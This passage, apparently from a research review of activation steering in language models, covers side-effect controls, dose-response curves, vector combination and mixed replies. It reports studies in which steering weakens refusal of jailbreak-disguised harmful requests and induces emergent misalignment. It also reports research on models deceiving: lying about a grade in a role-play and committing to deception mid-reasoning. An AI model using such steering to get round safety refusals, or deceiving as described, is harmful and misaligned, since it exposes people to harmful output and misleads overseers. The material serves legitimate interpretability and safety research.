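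Li and Kasneci's own tests suggest that the separation is not clean. When they dropped the constraint on mistaken refusals for one vector in Llama-3.1-8B, such refusals rose by 13 points. When they dropped the constraint on the intended effect instead, the effect reversed. Within each model, the cosine similarities between the directions learned for different traits ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, so the directions overlap but are not one common "safety" direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the average of the three directions from a new vector, for sycophancy, cut its side effect from 10.6 to 4.7 points.

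The same experiments support the view that overlap and disturbance both contribute. In the Qwen models, the original vectors raised jailbreak success in one direction and mostly lowered it in the other, as expected from overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest push along the vectors raised jailbreak success by 14 to 37 points, depending on the jailbreak, but the opposite push also raised it in five of the seven conditions, by up to 24 points. Korznikov and colleagues had found that random vectors weaken refusal in Llama-3.1-8B, among other models. The balance between a specific effect and a general disturbance therefore probably differs between models.

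### Three kinds of specificity

Researchers usually check whether steering produces the effect they wanted. Whether it leaves everything else alone is a separate matter, which Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call specificity. They distinguish three kinds:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic.
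- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same. If the aim is to stop a model refusing harmless questions, it should still refuse harmful ones.
- Robustness specificity means that this related behaviour also survives unusual or hostile conditions, so the model should still refuse when a jailbreak disguises the harmful request.

Most earlier studies of steering had checked only the first kind, or none. Goyal and Daumé III tested all three on four chat models with up to 8 billion parameters, using five methods to reduce refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. One method removes the part of the vector that overlaps with genuine refusal, and the others include refused harmful requests in their training examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the methods raised the share of these questions the model answered from 84% to between 88% and 94%. Scores on general tests mostly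 held up.

Without steering, the 8-billion-parameter Llama replied safely to 97% of plain harmful requests, and steering changed that by −10 to +1 points. When jailbreak text preceded the requests, it replied safely to 55% without steering, and all five steering methods reduced that by 19 to 30 points. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by as little as 5 points in one Qwen combination. A researcher who tested only general abilities and plain harmful requests would have concluded that the steering was precise.

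Goyal and Daumé III attribute this to the position of the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests with jailbreak text had activations close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model answer harmless requests also makes it answer disguised harmful ones. This explanation doesn't require a general disturbance, but their experiment cannot rule one out because it did not test random vectors. Requests with jailbreak text are also close to the point where the model switches from refusing to answering, so even a random vector would make the model answer more of them than of harmful requests without jailbreak text. The same pattern appeared when they steered models to rely on information in the prompt. The steered models still answered correctly when the prompt contained no extra information, but irrelevant information misled them more often.

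### When a feature's name does not predict its effect

Earlier research also found side effects that researchers did not expect. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports tests on 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet, mostly related to social bias and politics. Steering within a middle range of strengths changed the model's answers without much loss of general knowledge. Within that range, a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself. Two features related to neutrality and balance lowered bias scores in all nine categories, which suggests that broad effects can also be useful.

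The researchers concluded that the texts on which a feature is active do not determine what steering with it does. This helps the sceptics, since a feature's label is then weak evidence about the pathway it affects. It does not show that the effects are unspecific, because a feature could have a specific effect that its label fails to describe.

In a May 2026 update, Goel and colleagues found such cases. When they asked a Claude model for the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to represent "green" became active. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other changed nothing. The effects differed because the two features connect to different later features. The first leads to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The second leads to features for colour codes in computer code, and suppressing it did change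 the answer when they asked for the code for green. If suppression only caused a general disturbance, its effect would not depend on which of these questions they asked.

They then tested whether these connections help predict which feature will steer. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that changed the answer to a given question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked each group's features from most to least likely to be the effective one. The score is the effective feature's rank, rescaled so that 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. With only the texts on which each feature is most active, the score was 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes lowered it to 0.446, and adding the later features it connects to instead lowered it to 0.381. All three kinds of information together gave 0.355,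 which in a group of five would put the right feature at position 2.4 on average, compared with 2.8 for the texts alone.

The improvement is modest, and Goel and colleagues describe the work as preliminary. They also chose groups in which exactly one feature steers, so the experiment cannot show how often a typical feature has a precise effect. But the result suggests why a direction that detects a concept well can steer poorly, since the direction may have no connection to the computation a researcher hopes to change.

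### Controls and the explanations they rule out

Each finding above suggests a comparison that a steering study should include. Suppose a researcher builds a refusal vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, adds it to a model, and finds that refusals of harmful requests rise from 60% to 85%. Six controls would help show whether the vector acts on refusal.

1. Random vectors of equal length test whether any push of that size would have done the same. One random vector is not enough, because random vectors differ greatly in how disruptive they are. With 200 of them, the researcher can see where the 25-point rise falls in the whole range. Vectors of equal length can still disturb a model by different amounts, so it is better to match them also on how much they change predictions for unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker do.

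2. Shuffled labels test whether the recipe produces an effective vector whatever the contrast. The researcher mixes the 256 prompts, splits them at random into two sets and computes a difference in means as before. This is a harder test than a random direction, because the vector comes from real activations and so points in directions along which the model's activations normally vary. The shuffled vector will be short, about an eighth of the typical distance between one prompt's activation and the average, so the researcher must lengthen it to match the real one. Shuffling can't reveal a difference that accompanies the true labels, such as harmful prompts being longer on average. Only better matched prompts can remove that explanation.

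3. Unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and general knowledge, test whether the vector has made the model less able. A model that no longer understands a request may decline it for that reason. Passing this test says little about side effects closer to refusal, as Goyal and Daumé III's results show.

4. Fluency checks rule out broken text that the scoring counts as a change in behaviour. If the researcher counts every reply that does not help with a harmful request as a refusal, gibberish raises the refusal rate. The remedy is to measure perplexity and give incoherent replies a label of their own. This matters most at high strengths, where a model's text eventually collapses. Under the "compliant" persona vector, for example, most of the replies that were not refusals were incoherent.

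5. Harmless prompts test whether the vector simply makes the model refuse more of everything. If refusals of harmless requests rise from 5% to 30%, the increase is the same 25 points, and the vector has changed how readily the model refuses without improving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The set should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because clearly innocent ones may be too far from the threshold to reveal a shift. For a vector meant to make a model more helpful, the matching test is harmful requests, both plain and disguised.

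6. A second judge tests whether the change is in the scoring and not in the replies. Suppose the first judge mistakes cautious answers for refusals in 5% of unsteered replies, but in 20% of steered ones because the vector makes the model hedge. Up to 15 of the 25 points could then be the judge's mistake. The second judge should work differently from the first, for example a person instead of a model, and should score steered and unsteered replies without knowing which is which. It should also score replies that the first judge placed in each category, because checking only the replies labelled as refusals would never reveal the refusals it missed.

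## What a graded response to steering strength can show

Once a refusal vector has passed its controls, including the comparison with random vectors, a researcher can apply it at several strengths α and plot the refusal rate against α. This dose-response curve usually rises smoothly. The smooth rise could come from a growing push towards refusal that gradually overcomes a push towards compliance, from a single mechanism that controls refusal, or from a set of prompts that each switch abruptly from compliance to refusal at different strengths.

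### One curve, several mechanisms

The log-odds of refusal are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of refusing. They are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability. Suppose a model has one control for refusal, which starts at −2 and which steering raises by 2 for each unit of α:

P(refuse) = σ(−2 + 2α)

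The model refuses 12% of the time without steering, 50% at α = 1 and 88% at α = 2.

Suppose a different model has a signal R for refusing and a signal C for complying, and refuses with probability σ(R − C). If R = 1 + 1.5α and C = 3 − 0.5α, then R − C = −2 + 2α, and the curve is the same. The curve is also the same if R = 1 + 5α and C = 3 + 3α, though the vector then strengthens both signals. Testing more strengths or sampling more replies would not distinguish these cases, because the probability of refusal depends only on R − C. Distinguishing them requires evidence from inside the model, as it did for harm pressure.

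Measured curves have the same limitation. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), Tülu-3-8B refused 16% of 100 harmless prompts without steering, and a refusal vector raised this to 50% at a strength of 2, 98% at 4 and 100% at 6. A random direction never took the rate above 24%, so the effect is specific to the vector. In log-odds, refusal rose by about 1.7 over the first two units of strength and 3.9 over the next two. A linear control would give equal rises, but a single control can also respond unevenly, so this difference isn't evidence for two signals. The difference is also uncertain, because at 98% a few more or fewer refusals would change the log-odds a lot.

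### Why curves rise, peak and collapse

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what a difference-in-means vector should do as α grows. They analysed a simplified language model in which a concept is a set of tokens and steering changes each token's score in proportion to α. For a token z, let M(z) be the average logarithm of its probability after texts that express the concept, minus the same average for contrasting texts. If p(z) is the token's unsteered probability, its steered probability is

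p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

Suppose a reply can begin in only three ways, with "Sure" (M = 0), "However" (M = 1) or "Sorry" (M = 2), and that steering pushes towards refusal:

| α | "Sure" | "However" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

As steering gets stronger, "However" becomes more likely and then less likely, although the model has only one control and steering always pushes it in the same direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens in their simplified model follow this pattern, while the tokens with the largest M keep becoming more likely. A peak at a middle strength, such as in the rate of hedged replies, is therefore not evidence of a second signal.

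In the theory, the probability of the whole target concept follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. Tests on real models used 12 concepts, including evil, joy and lying, and a judge model labelled the replies. The curves were mostly S-shaped. In the exceptions, punctuation became the most probable next token over some range of strengths, and the text broke down.

The theory also predicts that, for small α, steering increases the model's prediction error on ordinary text by roughly ½Vα², where V measures how much M varies among the tokens the model would normally predict. Doubling a small α therefore doubles the change in each token's score but quadruples the increase in error. On a million tokens of web text, the measured error had the predicted U shape around α = 0.

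At very large α the error levels off, because transformers rescale activations before each block and before the output. When the steering vector is much longer than the original activation, the rescaled activation points almost exactly along the vector, so the model's predictions no longer depend on the prompt. At α = 200, the most probable next tokens under an "evil" vector included "horrifying" and "murderous". Under a "lying" vector they included "thieves" and "truth", which are related to the topic of lying but are not lies.

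Replies usually become incoherent well before that limit. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then added the average change in activations to the first 16 layers of the original model as a steering vector. The steered model was given 313 harmful requests, and a judge model scored each reply for coherence. The share of replies that were both harmful and coherent was 0.32% at α = 1, 8.63% at α = 2, 37.38% at α = 2.5, 12.78% at α = 3 and zero at α = 5.

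The first three figures are consistent with steering having one steady effect. In log-odds they rise by 3.4 per unit of α between 1 and 2 and by 3.7 per unit between 2 and 2.5, though the figure at α = 1 rests on one harmful reply. The coherence scores show that the later fall happened because the model mostly stopped writing sensible text, not because a safety mechanism resisted strong steering. All 313 replies were coherent at α = 1, but only 63 were at α = 3 and 4 at α = 5. Of the 63 coherent replies at α = 3, 40 were harmful, so the model had not gone back to refusing. One reply at that strength began with the same formatting marker four times in a row, and one at α = 5 began with end-of-text markers. Cao and colleagues warn against counting such outputs as refusals.

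The same breakdown can make a model seem to stop refusing. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that refusals of unsafe requests in two small Qwen3 models peaked at strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell to near zero. It attributes the fall to larger strengths disrupting the models' internal representations. Incoherent text counts as "not harmful" in one experiment and "not a refusal" in the other, so it lowers both measured rates. *Beyond Multiple Choice*, by Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, found that high strengths also consistently caused repetition and invented facts when models wrote summaries. The falling end of a dose-response curve therefore gives no information about pathways unless incoherent replies are counted separately.

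### Averages can hide abrupt switches

A refusal rate of 50% may mean that the model refuses every prompt half the time, or that it always refuses half the prompts and never refuses the rest. The first case suggests that steering gradually changes the probability of refusing each prompt. In the second, each decision is all-or-none, and the curve of refusal rate against steering strength shows only how many prompts have switched.

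The two cases can produce the same curve. Suppose the model refuses each prompt whenever α exceeds that prompt's own threshold. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails) centred at 1 with a scale of 0.5, the model refuses 12% of prompts at α = 0, half at α = 1 and 88% at α = 2. The average refusal rate is again σ(−2 + 2α), although the rate for each individual prompt is always 0 or 1.

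Resampling distinguishes the two cases. Suppose a researcher fixes α = 1 and generates 20 replies to each prompt. If the model has a 50% chance of refusing each prompt, about 96% of prompts will have between 6 and 14 refusals. If each prompt has a sharp threshold, every prompt will have either 0 or 20. The researcher must sample the replies at random, because a model that always picks its most probable token gives the same reply every time, which makes every prompt look all-or-none. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength, which is enough for this test, but they averaged the labels into one curve.

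Steering can also shift a model's answers to different prompts in opposite directions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) steered two chat models on 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about personality and opinions. At each of seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, it measured the score of the option that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other option, which equals the log-odds of choosing the first over the second. It then fitted a line to the results and called its slope steerability.

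The slope varied widely between prompts in every set. In some sets the prompts formed two clusters, and in several the vector pushed almost half of them away from the intended behaviour. Part of this variation came from the answer format. In many sets the vector worked better when the target answer had a particular letter, or was "Yes" instead of "No", even though the researchers had balanced the letters and the "Yes" and "No" answers when computing the vector.

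For example, suppose the behaviour itself contributes 0.5 to every prompt's slope, while the format adds 1 when the target answer is B and subtracts 1 when it is A. If the target answer is B for half the prompts and A for the rest, the slopes form two clusters, at 1.5 and −0.5. The average slope is 0.5, so the average curve rises steadily even though the vector makes the behaviour less likely on half of the prompts. In the real data, the format explained much of the variation in some sets and little in others.

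Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same problem in Llama 2 7B. Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of test questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 sets. They computed each vector from pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. Steering was stronger and more reliable when the activation differences pointed in similar directions across pairs.

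Later work turned this into a forecast. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared several predictors of steerability across six models and 38 sets of questions. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the difference in means divided by the total variance within the two groups:

SNR = |r|² / (total variance of group 1 + total variance of group 2)

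In the toy example of harmful and harmless prompts, r = (3, 0) and each group had variances of 2 and 1, so the ratio is 9/(3 + 3) = 1.5. Across the real models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known true direction for the behaviour, and the ratio closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91).

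They caution that these are correlations and that they tested only multiple-choice answers. Even so, the result suggests that when a vector has little effect, it may have missed the relevant direction, and there need not be an opposing signal.

### Refusal and compliance as two basins

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a mechanism that would make individual decisions close to all-or-none. It argues that a model's layers pull activations towards certain regions, called basins. Later layers largely correct a small push that leaves an activation in its original basin, but if a larger push carries the activation over the boundary, they pull it into the new basin.

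In a simple example, a single number represents the model's state, with −1 for compliance and +1 for refusal. Each layer replaces the current value x with tanh(3x), which moves values away from zero and towards ±1. Starting at −1, a push of 0.8 gives −0.2, which the next two layers turn into −0.54 and then −0.92, so the push has almost no lasting effect. A push of 1.2 gives +0.2, which becomes +0.54 and then +0.92, reversing the outcome.

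To find basins in real models, Finlayson and colleagues moved an activation around a circle, which keeps its length constant, and passed each point through several layers. They measured how quickly the output changed with the angle. Slow change marks a basin, because the layers are drawing nearby activations together, and fast change marks a boundary. Along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found two basins for many tokens in a reply, with activations from replies that complied in one and activations from refusals in the other.

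They then steered only the first token of the model's reply to a user who asked why the sky is blue, pushing it into the refusal basin more strongly than usual. The model refused, and the activations for later, unsteered tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin.

This demonstration is striking, but it uses illustrative prompts, and Finlayson and colleagues report no success rate for it. At least part of the effect also has a simpler explanation. Once a reply has opened like a refusal, that opening becomes part of the model's input for the next token, and the model tends to continue in the same way. Basins and the written text could each keep the refusal going. Replacing the first token with an ordinary one, while keeping its steered activation, would help to separate the two.

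In their larger experiment, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese and measured how often its most probable next token was in neither Chinese nor a neutral category such as punctuation. On 10,000 tokens from web text unlike the text used for tuning, this failure rate was 8.2% with the best fixed strength. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that it landed in the middle of the next basin, cut the rate to 6.6%. Choosing the best strength for each token with knowledge of the outcome gave 3.9%. The modest improvement from 8.2% to 6.6% supports the idea that tokens need different amounts of steering, which would make an average curve smooth.

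Two basins do not imply two competing signals. The tanh example has two basins but only one variable. Mutual suppression between a refusal signal and a compliance signal would also produce two basins, because the stronger signal would shut down the other. Abrupt switching therefore doesn't settle whether two signals are competing, and neither does a smooth curve.

### Two vectors, separately and together

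Steering with two vectors gives more information than steering with one. The researcher applies vector A alone, vector B alone and both at once, and compares the changes in log-odds. Starting from the earlier 12% refusal rate, the results might be:

| Condition | Refusal rate | Log-odds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12% | −2 | |
| A alone | 27% | −1 | +1 |
| B alone | 50% | 0 | +2 |
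| A and B, if their effects add | 73% | +1 | +3 |

Here the log-odds shifts of 1 and 2 sum to 3, as expected if A and B act independently on one decision. In percentage points, A adds 15, B adds 38 and the two together add 61, which would wrongly suggest that the vectors reinforce each other.

A shift clearly different from 3 suggests that the vectors interact. If the model refuses only 50% of prompts with both vectors on, A adds nothing once B is present, perhaps because both act through the same step and B has already saturated it. If it refuses 95%, a shift of 5, each vector makes the other more effective. The harm-pressure mechanism predicts something like this inside the attention heads, because it multiplies the strengths of the refusal and harm features. Doubling either strength from 1 to 2 raises their product by 1, while doubling both raises it by 3.

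However, the test can't distinguish independent competing signals from a single control. If one vector raises R by 1 and another lowers C by 2, the total shift is 3, just as it could be with two vectors acting on a single linear control. The test can detect routes that interact, such as one signal that switches another off.

The closest published version combines a steering vector with examples in the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements, some of them typical of a psychopath or a narcissist. Before each question they placed up to 128 examples answered in character. They also steered towards the character, and they found that the two effects add in log-odds:

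log-odds = b + aα + γN^c

N is the number of examples, b is the model's starting tendency, and a and γ are the sizes of the steering effect and the example effect. The exponent c is below 1, so each extra example adds less than the one before. With invented values of b = −4, a = 1, γ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the model reaches 50% after 64 examples without steering, 36 at α = 1 and 16 at α = 2.

This formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at strengths not used to fit it. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as changing the model's prior belief about its character, and the examples as evidence that updates this belief. The effects of steering and the examples added together only within a limited range of strengths. The researchers also fitted the formula to averages, which it matches better than the raw data. So their result doesn't show that the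 effects add for each prompt.

Refusal in reasoning models appears to involve an interaction between the activations and the written reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports experiments on 100 harmful requests that such models refuse. Steering worked better when the model could rewrite its reasoning under steering than when the reasoning stayed fixed. Compliant reasoning from a steered run also influenced the unsteered model. The written reasoning and the activations therefore both contribute to refusal, and changing one only partly changes the other. Experiments of this kind could supply the four conditions in the table, with the type of reasoning in place of the second vector.

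Saturation is one of several things that can look like an interaction between steering vectors. If a model refuses all 100 test prompts, the data put no upper limit on its log-odds of refusal, and the researcher can say with reasonable confidence only that the true rate is above about 97%. Adding a second vector then can't raise the measured rate. The best starting point is a refusal rate low enough that the model stays well short of 100% even with the vectors combined.

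Rescaling inside the model also makes combined effects smaller than the sum of the separate ones. If an activation has length 10 and no component along the refusal direction, that component becomes 0.45 of the total length after a push of 5 along the direction, 0.71 after a push of 10, and 0.83 after both, which is less than the sum of 1.15. Applying A at twice its strength is a useful control. If that gives less than twice the shift, a similar shortfall for A and B together needs no special explanation.

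Averaging over prompts can create an interaction that no single prompt has. Suppose half the prompts start at log-odds of −6 and half at 0, and that vector A adds exactly 1 and vector B exactly 2 to every prompt. If the refusal rates are pooled before converting to log-odds, A appears to add 0.55 and B 0.89, which predicts an increase of 1.44 for both together, but the actual increase is only 1.09. Estimating the log-odds for each prompt, by resampling or from the model's token probabilities, before combining the results avoids this.

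The vectors can also interfere with each other. *ORBIT* (2026) found that vectors for different traits vary widely in length, so a long one can dominate a sum. The cosine similarity was −0.45 between its vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If all four had length 1, the first pair would sum to a vector of length 1.05 and the second to one of length 1.71, so the second sum would disturb the model more. One remedy is to remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, a method that *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) includes in its comparison of ways to combine vectors. For the interaction test, the researcher must then measure the altered vector's effect on its own, because it is no longer the vector B in the table.

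### Whether a larger α means more of the same concept

All of these analyses treat α as an amount, so that doubling α along a refusal direction doubles the refusal signal. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (John Hewitt, Columbia University, November 2026) showed that this assumption can fail badly. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. Each of four steering strengths brings out a different one of these tasks and not the other three.

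An ordinary network can do this because its feed-forward blocks can respond to a limited range of values. Many networks use the function relu(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum relu(x − 1) − 2·relu(x − 2) + relu(x − 3) is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is 0 again from x = 3 onwards. A model that computes something like this along the steering direction, with different ranges for different behaviours, would change from one behaviour to another as α grows. This only illustrates what is possible, since Hewitt's result is about the vector's effects, not the computation behind them.

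Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. A researcher who ran the interaction test and scored only the first two tasks would find that the vectors cancel, and might wrongly infer that they oppose each other.

One objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors, whereas a difference in means comes from the model's own activations on real text. Hewitt replies that a mean of activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that trained vectors often steer better. He invites critics to define naturalness in a way that excludes his counterexamples. His reply shows that the objection needs such a definition, but not that it is wrong. The experiments prove that such vectors exist but give little evidence of how often a standard recipe produces one. For refusal vectors, the smooth curves from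 several recipes suggest that α behaves like an amount over a moderate range.

A graded response to α does not show what the steering vector represents. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla computed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, using four methods at five layers, and broke each vector into features with a sparse autoencoder. If a vector encoded its named concept, the features for that concept should have been among its 20 strongest. They were at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance would predict. The autoencoder may be partly responsible, because it is trained on activations, and a difference between average activations can be quite unlike any single activation. Still, the result means that a vector's name and its effect on replies are weak evidence of what it adds.

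A researcher can guard against the problem Hewitt describes by scoring replies at every strength for behaviours other than the target. If a vector produced refusal at α = 2 and flattery at α = 4, a plot of refusal alone would show a drop that looked like ordinary overdosing, even if the text stayed fluent.

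## What mixed and self-contradicting answers can show

A dose-response curve counts each reply as one behaviour or another, but some replies show signs of both. A steered model may decline a request and then carry it out, or reason its way to one answer and print a different one. Such replies could come from separate competing signals, each of which determines the output for a few sentences. They could also come from a single control, because the model writes one token at a time and could choose some tokens one way and some the other.

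### Four kinds of mixed answer

| Kind | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|
| Refusal followed by help | Asked for a limerick about a lazy cat, the model declines to mock animals, then writes the limerick. |
| Help followed by withdrawal | Asked for a packing list for a hike, the model lists boots and a map, then declines to give travel advice. |
| Reasoning that disagrees with the answer | The model works out that a 35-minute train leaving at 2:40 arrives at 3:15, then answers 3:45. |
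| Mid-reply self-correction | Asked how to calculate a probability, the model writes about standing and sitting, announces a mistake and starts again. |

The self-correction comes from a real steering experiment, and the other illustrations are invented.

Refusal followed by help can be common. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured how strongly an unsteered model, after further training on harmful data, favoured opening its reply with a refusal. On 68 requests this preference was between 0.6 and 0.9, yet 52 of the replies went on to give harmful content. Measuring only the probability of an opening refusal token would therefore overstate how often such a model refuses.

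Some newer scoring schemes record the two parts of a mixed reply separately. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) scores whether a reply legitimises a harmful aim separately from whether it helps to achieve it, so a reply can be recorded as both condemning the aim and supplying useful instructions. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which studies refusals when a model samples its tokens more randomly, records whether a reply had started to give the requested content, beyond a bare "Sure", before it declined.

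### A printed answer can hide a near tie

A reply that looks consistent can still come from a model that was close to answering differently. Zou and colleagues cast a chat model as a student who got a D− and threw out the teacher's gradebook. When the teacher asked the students to report their own grades, the model replied that it would admit to the D−. When it wrote the letter, its probabilities were 11.3% for A, 11.6% for B, 37.3% for C and 39.8% for D.

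The model always chose its most probable token, so it gave the honest answer, which was 2.5 percentage points more probable than C. The three false grades had a combined probability of 60.2%, so the model would have lied in about six replies out of ten if it had sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities. When Zou and colleagues added that the student couldn't risk a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and described this as a lie. They conclude that a model's final output may not fully reflect its tendency to be honest or dishonest.

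A near tie can come from one mechanism rather than two competing ones. Suppose one control raises or lowers the score of the true grade and leaves the other three scores unchanged. Raising that score by 1 would increase the probability of D from 39.8% to 64%, and lowering it by 1 would reduce it to 20%. This control would produce a near tie around the middle of its range. Two strong opposing signals would give the same four probabilities, and so would uncertainty about which letter the story calls for.

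Competition can also occur without showing in the reply. Under harm pressure, Claude simply gave a wrong answer, and only its internal features showed that it still represented the right one.

### Written reasoning as a second influence

A reasoning model's written thinking is part of the input to its answer, so steering can change the answer directly or by changing the reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction*, published in May 2026, separated these effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. The researchers steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses.

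| Written reasoning | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% or 43%, depending on the vector |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

The most informative result is in the last row. With no vector active during the answer, the rewritten reasoning alone made the model comply with almost half the requests, so the written text influences the answer in its own right. The original reasoning seems to have weakened the vector's effect, since compliance was much higher without that reasoning.

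The study never removed the reasoning without also steering, so removal alone might explain part of the 70%. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* makes this less likely, because cutting the reasoning short made the models in its experiment refuse more often.

Four of the rows form the two-by-two test described earlier for pairs of vectors. Steering alone adds 39 points, the rewritten reasoning alone adds 48, and both together give 94% compliance, roughly what two separate influences on a single decision would produce. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, but the log-odds give no evidence that the two reinforce each other. Starting from 3%, about the highest rate consistent with no compliance in 100 requests, adding the two shifts in log-odds predicts 95% compliance with both, and a lower starting rate predicts more.

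The original reasoning and the vector opposed each other only because the researchers added the vector. Without it, the model's activations and reasoning both led to refusal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that written reasoning also influences refusal, but weak evidence that the unsteered model contains a signal pushing towards compliance.

On simpler questions, an answer can depend much less on the reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) had five small chat models reason through yes-or-no questions before answering. On most tasks, the activations just before the reasoning began predicted the final answer well. When the researchers steered the models from correct answers towards wrong ones, some replies supported the new answer with a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true premises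 but gave a conclusion that did not follow from them.

Cox and colleagues take the second pattern as evidence that steering can change the answer without acting through the written reasoning. But they note that the vector was still active when the model wrote its answer, so it may only have made the wrong letter more probable at that point. Switching the vector off just before the answer would test this.

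### Finding the sentence that settles the outcome

Resampling the rest of a partly written reply can show how much the existing text determines the outcome. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four reasoning models write five separate passages of reasoning for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, and then five answers for each passage. If a model refuses in all five answers after one passage and complies in all five after another, the outcome depends on the passage rather than on chance in the final answer. Holding the reasoning fixed greatly reduced the variation in outcomes for all four models.

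On prompts where the reasoning made the difference between refusal and compliance, its first few sentences usually settled the outcome in a distilled Llama model. Of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could lead almost always to refusal and the other almost always to compliance. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome took shape more gradually.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, applied the same idea to deception. They built five scenarios in which deceiving pays but nobody tells the model to deceive. In one, a card player lays cards face down and announces what they are. A program knows the true cards, so no judge has to decide whether the announcement is false. Merrill and Srivastava fixed a model's reasoning up to a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and recorded how many ended in deception. The effect of sentence k is

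Δ_k = P(deception | sentences 1 to k) − P(deception | sentences 1 to k − 1)

Suppose 20 of 50 continuations are deceptive when the text is fixed through sentence 11, and 40 of 50 are when it is fixed through sentence 12. The deception rate then rises by Δ₁₂ = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Merrill and Srivastava call any rise above 0.3 a commitment juncture. With 50 samples, a rise of 0.3 is about three standard errors, so chance would rarely produce one that large.

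Between 16% and 58% of deceptive replies contained such a juncture, depending on the model. On average it came 57 to 67% of the way through the reasoning, much later than the openings that determined whether the distilled Llama model refused. In the remaining replies, the probability of deception presumably rose in smaller steps or was high from the start. A majority of human readers predicted deception in 26% of cases when the text stopped just before the juncture, and in 79% when the text included it.

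Merrill and Srivastava also found small sets of attention heads, at most 8.3% of each model's total, that contributed to the commitment. They chose these heads using only the card game. Replacing the heads' activations with activations from an honest continuation made the deceptive sentence 31 to 77% less probable in the other four scenarios. Doing the same with an equal number of random heads usually had a much smaller effect.

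For one model, they made a steering vector from the difference between honest and deceptive activations in these heads and added it for only 50 tokens, starting just before a juncture. Deception fell in all five scenarios, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. They regard this as a lower bound on what steering could achieve, because the model can still commit to deceiving after the vector is switched off. Their labels are somewhat crude in one scenario, where a maze guide is paid for each instruction. Any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, although an honest but incompetent guide would make the same moves.

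One control and one sampled sentence could be enough to produce a commitment juncture, without two competing signals. Before the juncture, the same text can lead to either ending, as in the exam-grade example. Once the model has written something like "I'll say they are queens", it tends to act on that sentence.

### Recovering from steering in mid-reply

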